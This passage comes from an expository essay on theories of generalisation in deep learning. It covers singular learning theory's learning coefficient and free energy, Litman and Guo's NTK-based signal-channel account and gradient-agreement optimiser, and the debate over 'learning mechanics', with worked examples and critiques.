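The learning coefficient λ avoids the main problem with sharpness. At the minimum (a, 0), the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of (ab)² is 2a², which varies along the line b = 0, while λ is ½ at every point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that λ can also differ between losses with the same set of minima. For instance, b² and b⁴ are both zero only when b = 0, but λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second.

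### The free energy

To see why Bayesian learning favours a small λ, consider how much of the posterior a region of weights receives. With n examples, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum L lose most of their weight, because e^(−nL) falls so quickly. The settings that remain have a volume of about n^(−λ), so the region's total is about e^(−nL)n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

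nL + λ log n,

and regions with a lower free energy receive more of the posterior. Among regions with equal loss, the one with the smallest λ therefore wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) uses to explain which of several algorithms a network would learn.

The balance between the two terms changes with the amount of data. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The simpler region has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples, and the more accurate region has the lower free energy after that. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch suddenly from one solution to another as data accumulate.

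The theory also predicts the size of the error, whereas most generalisation theory gives only upper limits. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected excess loss on new data as λ/n for large n. In the two-weight example with 1,000 training examples, this is 0.0005 for the singular model and 0.001 for the regular one. But the standard form of this result requires that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and that the loss is smooth and has a power series around every point. ReLU networks do not generally meet the second condition. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists similar technical conditions.

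### The learning coefficient and compression

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length. It proves that a sender and receiver who share a model can encode n examples with about λ log n more units of information than if they knew the true distribution. The sender first transmits a function from the model, then the data. Specifying the function to the accuracy that n examples justify only requires identifying a region of volume n^(−λ), which takes λ log n units. A regular model with d weights would need (d/2) log n. Singular learning theory and compression bounds therefore measure simplicity in related ways.

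Researchers estimate λ around the weights that training reached. They move the weights around nearby with noisy gradient steps, measure the average rise in loss, and multiply it by a factor that offsets the noise level. In a bowl-shaped minimum, each direction adds ½ to the estimate, however steep the bowl is, while a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ at many training checkpoints for Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the number of levels at which the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with R² of 0.98 or more. Models with a higher λ were harder to compress, as the theory predicts.

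The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Both quantities generally rose during training, so anything else that grew steadily would also have correlated with compressibility. Estimates of λ were only in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. The estimates also depend on the noise level, and the level the theory prescribes was too unstable to use. The method can be accurate, though, for deep linear networks, whose true λ is known. The experiment compared λ with compressibility, not test error, so it doesn't test the λ/n prediction.

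### From Bayesian averaging to SGD

The theorems describe an average over the whole posterior, but SGD ends at one weight setting and may never go near the region that dominates the posterior. Proponents have several replies.

One option is to apply the theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model and uses that model to study the network. This makes λ a legitimate description of whatever solution SGD has reached. Like a compression bound, though, this approach doesn't explain why SGD reached that solution.

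*Math for AI safety* replies that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they look, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But approximating that rule at each step can still lead to a very different final distribution, and the theorems concern the final distribution.

*From Global to Local* (2025) cites several experimental studies in which changes in the estimated λ during training coincided with changes in what the network could do. These changes resemble the sudden switches of a Bayesian learner, except that they happen as SGD training continues rather than as data accumulate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but the link to SGD as a conjecture.

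The most direct reply is to show that noisy gradient descent itself moves towards more singular solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with a very small learning rate and random noise equally strong in every direction. For the loss (ab)², suppose the weights start at (a, 0). Noise keeps pushing b away from zero, and the loss pushes it back. Whenever b is not zero, the gradient also pushes a towards zero. Averaged over the fluctuations of b, this push is proportional to 1/a, so it gets stronger as a shrinks. Larsson expects the weights to reach (0, 0), the most singular point, and stay there.

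For general losses, he derives a candidate for the limiting motion and shows that it too is strongly biased towards more singular sets of solutions, but he has not proved that the process converges to this motion. The noise in real SGD is not equally strong in all directions, and his method doesn't cover ReLU. He also analyses the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's results depend on the loss over the whole data distribution. In the example, moving to (0, 0) doesn't improve generalisation, because every setting on the two lines computes the same function. To explain test accuracy, the drift would have to lead from one function to another that predicts better.

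## Unifying by training dynamics: signal directions and learning mechanics

A change in the weights affects test accuracy only if it changes the network's predictions, so a theory can track the predictions rather than the weights. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Elon Litman and Gabe Guo, does this with a neural tangent kernel (NTK) that changes as the network learns features. It attributes benign overfitting, double descent, implicit bias and grokking to a single process.

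### Errors that training can and cannot reduce

Suppose a network has one output and n training examples, and r is the list of its errors on them. With squared-error loss and very small steps, the errors change at the rate

dr/dt = −**K**(t)r/n,

where **K**(t) is the matrix of NTK values between the training examples at time t. The prediction at a new input follows the same equation, with the kernel values between that input and the training examples in place of **K**(t). If the kernel stays constant, this is ordinary kernel regression.

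Each eigenvector of **K**/n is then a pattern of errors that shrinks at its own rate. By time 10, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 has shrunk to about 0.005% of its starting size, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.001 is still at 99%.

When the kernel changes, a pattern that shrinks slowly at first may shrink quickly later. Litman and Guo therefore add up the loss that training would have removed from each possible starting pattern over the whole run. Patterns with a total of exactly zero form the reservoir, and the patterns perpendicular to them form the signal channel.

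Errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. At each moment, training moves the weights along a sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by the error on that example, and the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of this sum. If a pattern of errors never lowers the loss, its sum is always zero, so it never moves the weights and changes no predictions.

We can see this in the two-weight model by training it on two copies of the input (1, 2), one labelled 5 and the other 7. The model has to give both copies the same output, so it settles at 6, with errors of 1 and −1. This pattern has an eigenvalue of zero. Labels of 0 and 12 would leave much larger errors, but the weights would still end at (1.2, 2.4), so every test prediction would be the same.

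### Why signal accumulates faster than noise

Noise in the signal channel does affect test predictions, but Litman and Guo argue that SGD limits the damage. They split each step into the average gradient over the training set and a random fluctuation from the choice of batch. In a direction that reflects a real pattern, the average gradient keeps pushing the same way, so its effect on test predictions grows in proportion to training time T. The fluctuations partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √(ηT/b) for learning rate η and batch size b.

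A direction that reflects only noise has an average gradient of zero on fresh data. On a training set of n examples, its average gradient is of order 1/√n, so its effect grows as T/√n, where T is the learning rate times the number of steps. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, T is 100. Ignoring constants, the real pattern then contributes 100, the memorised noise 1 and the random variation between batches 0.3.

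These rates hold only while the pattern is still unlearned, because its gradient shrinks as the network fits it. The 1/√n figure also depends on a stability assumption, which is that replacing two training examples with fresh ones changes the gradient on either original, in the noise directions, by an amount of order 1/n. This is hard to reconcile with memorisation, because a network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no error on that example but would probably have a large error if the example had not been in the training set.

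Under this argument, random batches have no advantage either, because they add the fluctuation term that full-batch training removes. This agrees with experiments in which Geiping and colleagues matched SGD using full batches, but it does not support the idea that SGD's randomness suppresses memorisation.

### The four effects

For squared-error loss, Litman and Guo divide the test error into the part of the true rule that training failed to transfer, noise in the reservoir, which adds nothing, and noise in the signal channel. They then place each effect within this division:

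| Effect | Explanation in the theory |
|---|---|
| Implicit bias | The signal channel fills from the largest eigenvalue down |
| Benign overfitting | The noise lies in the reservoir |
| Double descent | Noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as the model grows past the interpolation threshold |
| Grokking | The useful pattern starts in the reservoir and enters the signal channel as the kernel changes |

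The account of implicit bias is the standard one for kernel regression, and that of grokking is plausible but incomplete. In these equations, test predictions can change only while some training error remains. Litman and Guo prove that any later change is at most a "visibility" factor times the square root of the further fall in training loss. If the loss has already fallen to 0.0001, changing a test output by 1 requires a visibility factor of at least 100.

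A network may well have such a factor, but the theory does not predict which networks will. Weight decay can also change predictions after the errors have vanished, as it did in the diagonal network, but the main equations do not include it.

### Fitted noise is not in the reservoir

A more basic problem with the account of benign overfitting is that the reservoir holds noise the network fails to fit, whereas benign overfitting concerns noise it fits exactly. An overparameterised network's kernel matrix usually has full rank, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, so the exact reservoir is empty if the kernel is fixed. A changing kernel does not help, because errors in the reservoir stay the same throughout training, and a network that ends with zero training error must have had none there to begin with.

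One could reply that patterns with very small eigenvalues form a soft reservoir. *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a reading note on the blog post where Litman first described the theory, treats the strict reservoir as an idealisation and says that the soft one needs a quantitative treatment. Litman and Guo provide part of that treatment by showing that a pattern's effect on test predictions is at most proportional to the square root of its total in the loss calculation, so a pattern that training has barely acted on has little effect.

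But this protection disappears if training continues. For a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.001, 99 per cent of the error remains at time 10 but less than 1 per cent at time 5,000. By then the pattern is almost as much a part of the signal channel as one with an eigenvalue of 1. The soft reservoir therefore explains why stopping early helps, but this idea is older. *Overparameterization without Overfitting* (2019) had already used an adjustable cutoff to divide such directions into an "information" space, where learning is fast, and a "nuisance" space with small singular values.

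For a fixed kernel, the appendix to Litman and Guo's paper gives the actual cost of fitting noise. If the labels have noise of variance σ² and training continues until it fits them all, the noise adds

σ² Σ tⱼ²/κⱼ

to the expected squared error at a test input. Here κⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of **K**, and tⱼ is how far the test prediction moves when the weights move one unit in the corresponding direction.

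In the two-weight model with one training example, the only eigenvalue is 5, so there is no reservoir. At the new input (1, 0), t² is 1/5 and the noise adds 0.04σ². At (2, −1), t is zero, so the noise adds nothing even though the model has fitted that noise exactly. Fitted noise is harmless when the directions that store it hardly affect the test prediction. A small eigenvalue increases the noise's contribution, because κⱼ is in the denominator.

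The formula also explains double descent better than movement in and out of a reservoir does. When averaged over Gaussian inputs, it gives the variances calculated earlier for linear regression, which fell a hundredfold between 110 and 1,000 features. The reservoir cannot account for this fall because the kernel matrix has full rank at both sizes, which leaves the reservoir empty. The variance falls because the smallest eigenvalues, which are close to zero near the threshold, grow as features are added.

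Litman and Guo confirm in a simulation that test error rises in proportion to the quantity in this formula when a model interpolates pure noise. They take this as proof that the noise is trapped in the reservoir. Yet noise in the exact reservoir would add nothing to test error, so the result is better evidence for the formula than for the claim that the noise is trapped.

In another of Litman and Guo's experiments, 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Training loss vanished, test loss grew, and the signal channel contained the wrong labels as well as the real pattern. To separate the two, they introduce a measure of complexity and rank patterns by how much loss training removed per unit of complexity. The theorem allows many such measures, so researchers have to choose one. Here the theory relies on a preference for simplicity, as compression-based accounts do.

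### Predicting test changes from training changes

The most distinctive theorem applies to networks that learn features. With squared-error loss, the change in test predictions equals a matrix A times the change in training predictions, however much the kernel changes. Litman and Guo checked this in a run where the kernel changed by as much as 4.8 times its original size before the change settled at 2.4 times. The predicted changes on test inputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes and a relative error of 0.165.

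An error of 16.5 per cent is good agreement for a run so far outside the lazy regime, but the theorem describes an exact match. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps, which may explain some of the difference. The paper does not identify the network or dataset, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

The larger difficulty is that A depends on the kernel between the test and training inputs throughout training, so anyone who can calculate it already has the trained network and can read off its test predictions. If the kernel were fixed, we could calculate A before training. For a network that learns features, the theorem describes how training and test predictions were related but does not let us calculate either in advance.

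We also cannot work out A from the training set alone. Litman and Guo prove that two networks can have the same outputs, losses and kernels on the training set throughout training, yet make different predictions at a new input. In the proof, they add a bump to the network's function, and this bump is zero at every training input but nonzero at the new one.

The paper limits such bumps by assuming that the network is smooth. It proves an upper limit on test error that shrinks as the training inputs cover the space more densely, though the limit depends on how smooth the network remains throughout training. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, the network needs more than d/2 derivatives with respect to its input, or more than 50 for d = 100. Litman and Guo accept that such smoothness arguments are most informative for low-dimensional data. Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't cover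 ReLU networks, because it requires two continuous derivatives with respect to the weights.

### An optimiser that skips noisy updates

Litman and Guo also derive a rule for when to update a weight. If each example in a batch were held out in turn and a step taken using the others, the weight's average contribution to lowering the held-out example's loss would be proportional to μ² − s²/(b − 1). Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of that weight's gradients across the b examples in the batch. The rule updates the weight only if this quantity is positive.

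Suppose a batch of five examples gives gradients of 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 for one weight. The mean is 3 and the variance is 0.4, so the squared mean minus a quarter of the variance is 9 − 0.1 = 8.9. This is positive, so the rule updates the weight. If the gradients are 6, −5, 4, −4 and 4, the mean is 1 and the variance is 20.8. The result is then 1 − 5.2 = −4.2, so the rule does not update the weight. In practice, the optimiser adds a gradual version of this rule to Adam, using running averages that require one extra stored number per weight.

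The new rule reportedly needed far fewer training steps than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. A small transformer trained on a quarter of the table for division modulo 97 reached 95 per cent test accuracy after 5,950 steps with the new rule and 29,450 with AdamW. In a network trained to solve a differential equation from noisy starting data, the new rule reached a target error in 1,400 steps, or 2,500 without its warm-up phase, while the best-tuned AdamW needed 3,300.

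A third test fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the labels swapped in 30 per cent of the pairs. Accuracy on clean pairs was 64.1 per cent with the new rule and 56.6 per cent with AdamW. The new rule also kept the model about three times closer to its starting behaviour than AdamW did. However, both methods used the same settings and the new rule only shrinks updates, so some of the benefit might come from smaller steps, which AdamW would also take with a lower learning rate.

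*eNTK eigenvalue spectrum* calls the training rule the real test of the theory, because an explanation made up after the fact would be unlikely to produce one. But deriving the rule requires only the idea of holding out examples, not the concept of a reservoir.

It also assumes that each batch is independent of the current weights, which is true only on the first pass through the data. The modular-arithmetic experiment reuses its small training set many times, so the guarantee does not cover the most striking result. The experiments still suggest that updates are more useful when examples agree on them than when they conflict.

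Li and Xu (2026) published another general account in the same month, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They conclude that a "pointwise, feature-spectrum-aware complexity" sharply explains generalisation in practical networks. Their complexity-based account and one based on the path of training could both be correct, as the explanations based on signal accumulation and stability were for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier.

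### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, but from many partial results rather than one theorem. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe how training moves a network and predict coarse quantities, such as test error and sharpness, without tracking every weight. They give five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

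| Line of evidence | Examples in deep learning | Examples in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that theorists can solve exactly | Deep linear networks, kernel regression | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width or depth, lazy and rich training | Infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | The laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
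| Theories of training settings | Effects of step size, scaling with width | Scaling analysis |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Similar features in different models | Critical phenomena |

Simon and colleagues also set seven requirements. The theory should be fundamental, meaning it eventually derives its assumptions from the equations of training, and it should be mathematical. It should make predictions that simple experiments can check, and it should cover training, internal features and final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working. Litman and Guo's theory is fundamental and mathematical, but for networks that learn features it does not yet make predictions that simple experiments can check.

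Researchers in this programme prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. For example, the calculation of double descent in linear regression predicts the average error for each number of features, and an experiment could contradict any of these predictions. The calculation can be this specific because it assumes a particular distribution of features and noise. Because of that assumption, the theorems that rule out accurate estimates for every distribution at once do not apply to it.

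Nobody has a comparable description of photographs or text. Simon and colleagues see the obstacle as complexity rather than lack of access, because the equations of training are known and researchers can record every weight and gradient. They acknowledge that this complexity includes the data, whose distributions have "defied simple characterization".

### The dispute over whether such a theory is coming

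Critics object that learning mechanics succeeds partly because its goals are modest. A theory of coarse quantities could predict test error accurately without identifying the algorithm a particular network had learned, so it might not amount to a theory of deep learning as a whole. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that a theory that described everything would be as useless as a map at the full resolution of the world. They leave the study of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network, and compare the two fields to physics and biology.

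The objection matters less for generalisation, because test error is itself a coarse quantity. It would matter more if two networks with equal test error on one dataset behaved very differently on inputs from another source.

A second criticism is that the work has had little practical use and mostly explains effects that experimenters had already found. Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They reply that it has begun to help, and cite new optimisers, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and scaling laws that guide the use of computing power. Scaling laws are weak support, because researchers found them by measurement.

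Their better example is the transfer of settings from small networks to large ones. The maximal update parameterisation specifies how to rescale starting weights and learning rates so that features keep changing by a similar amount as a network gets wider. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. Sceptics answer that simple linear models or trial and error lead to much the same rules.

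At least one critic has softened the charge because of this method's history. Around 2018, several groups analysed two-layer networks in the infinite-width limit where features still change. Other researchers had studied how signals pass through deep networks with random weights before training. Greg Yang's later work on the parameterisation drew on this research, which had built up results over years and made predictions that experiments confirmed.

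The same critic thinks the field is still far from an established theory of why SGD generalises, why particular architectures work and which features they learn. On this view, the infinite-width results address different questions from those raised by the random-label experiment and the failure of uniform convergence. This criticism is fair for the maximal update parameterisation, which keeps training well behaved but does not predict test error. It is too harsh on the kernel results, which predict test error and distinguish real labels from random ones, though only for networks that behave as if linear in their weights.

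Some researchers instead attribute the slow progress to the lack of a theory of data. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this view, since learning from examples is impossible without some regularity in their source. In kernel regression, theorists know that the facts they need about the data are the kernel's eigenvalues and how the true rule divides among its eigenvectors. They don't yet have an equivalent list for networks that learn features.

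However, data alone cannot fully explain generalisation, because Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted the same images perfectly and still differed widely in test accuracy. To predict that difference, a theory would have to describe the network as well as the images.
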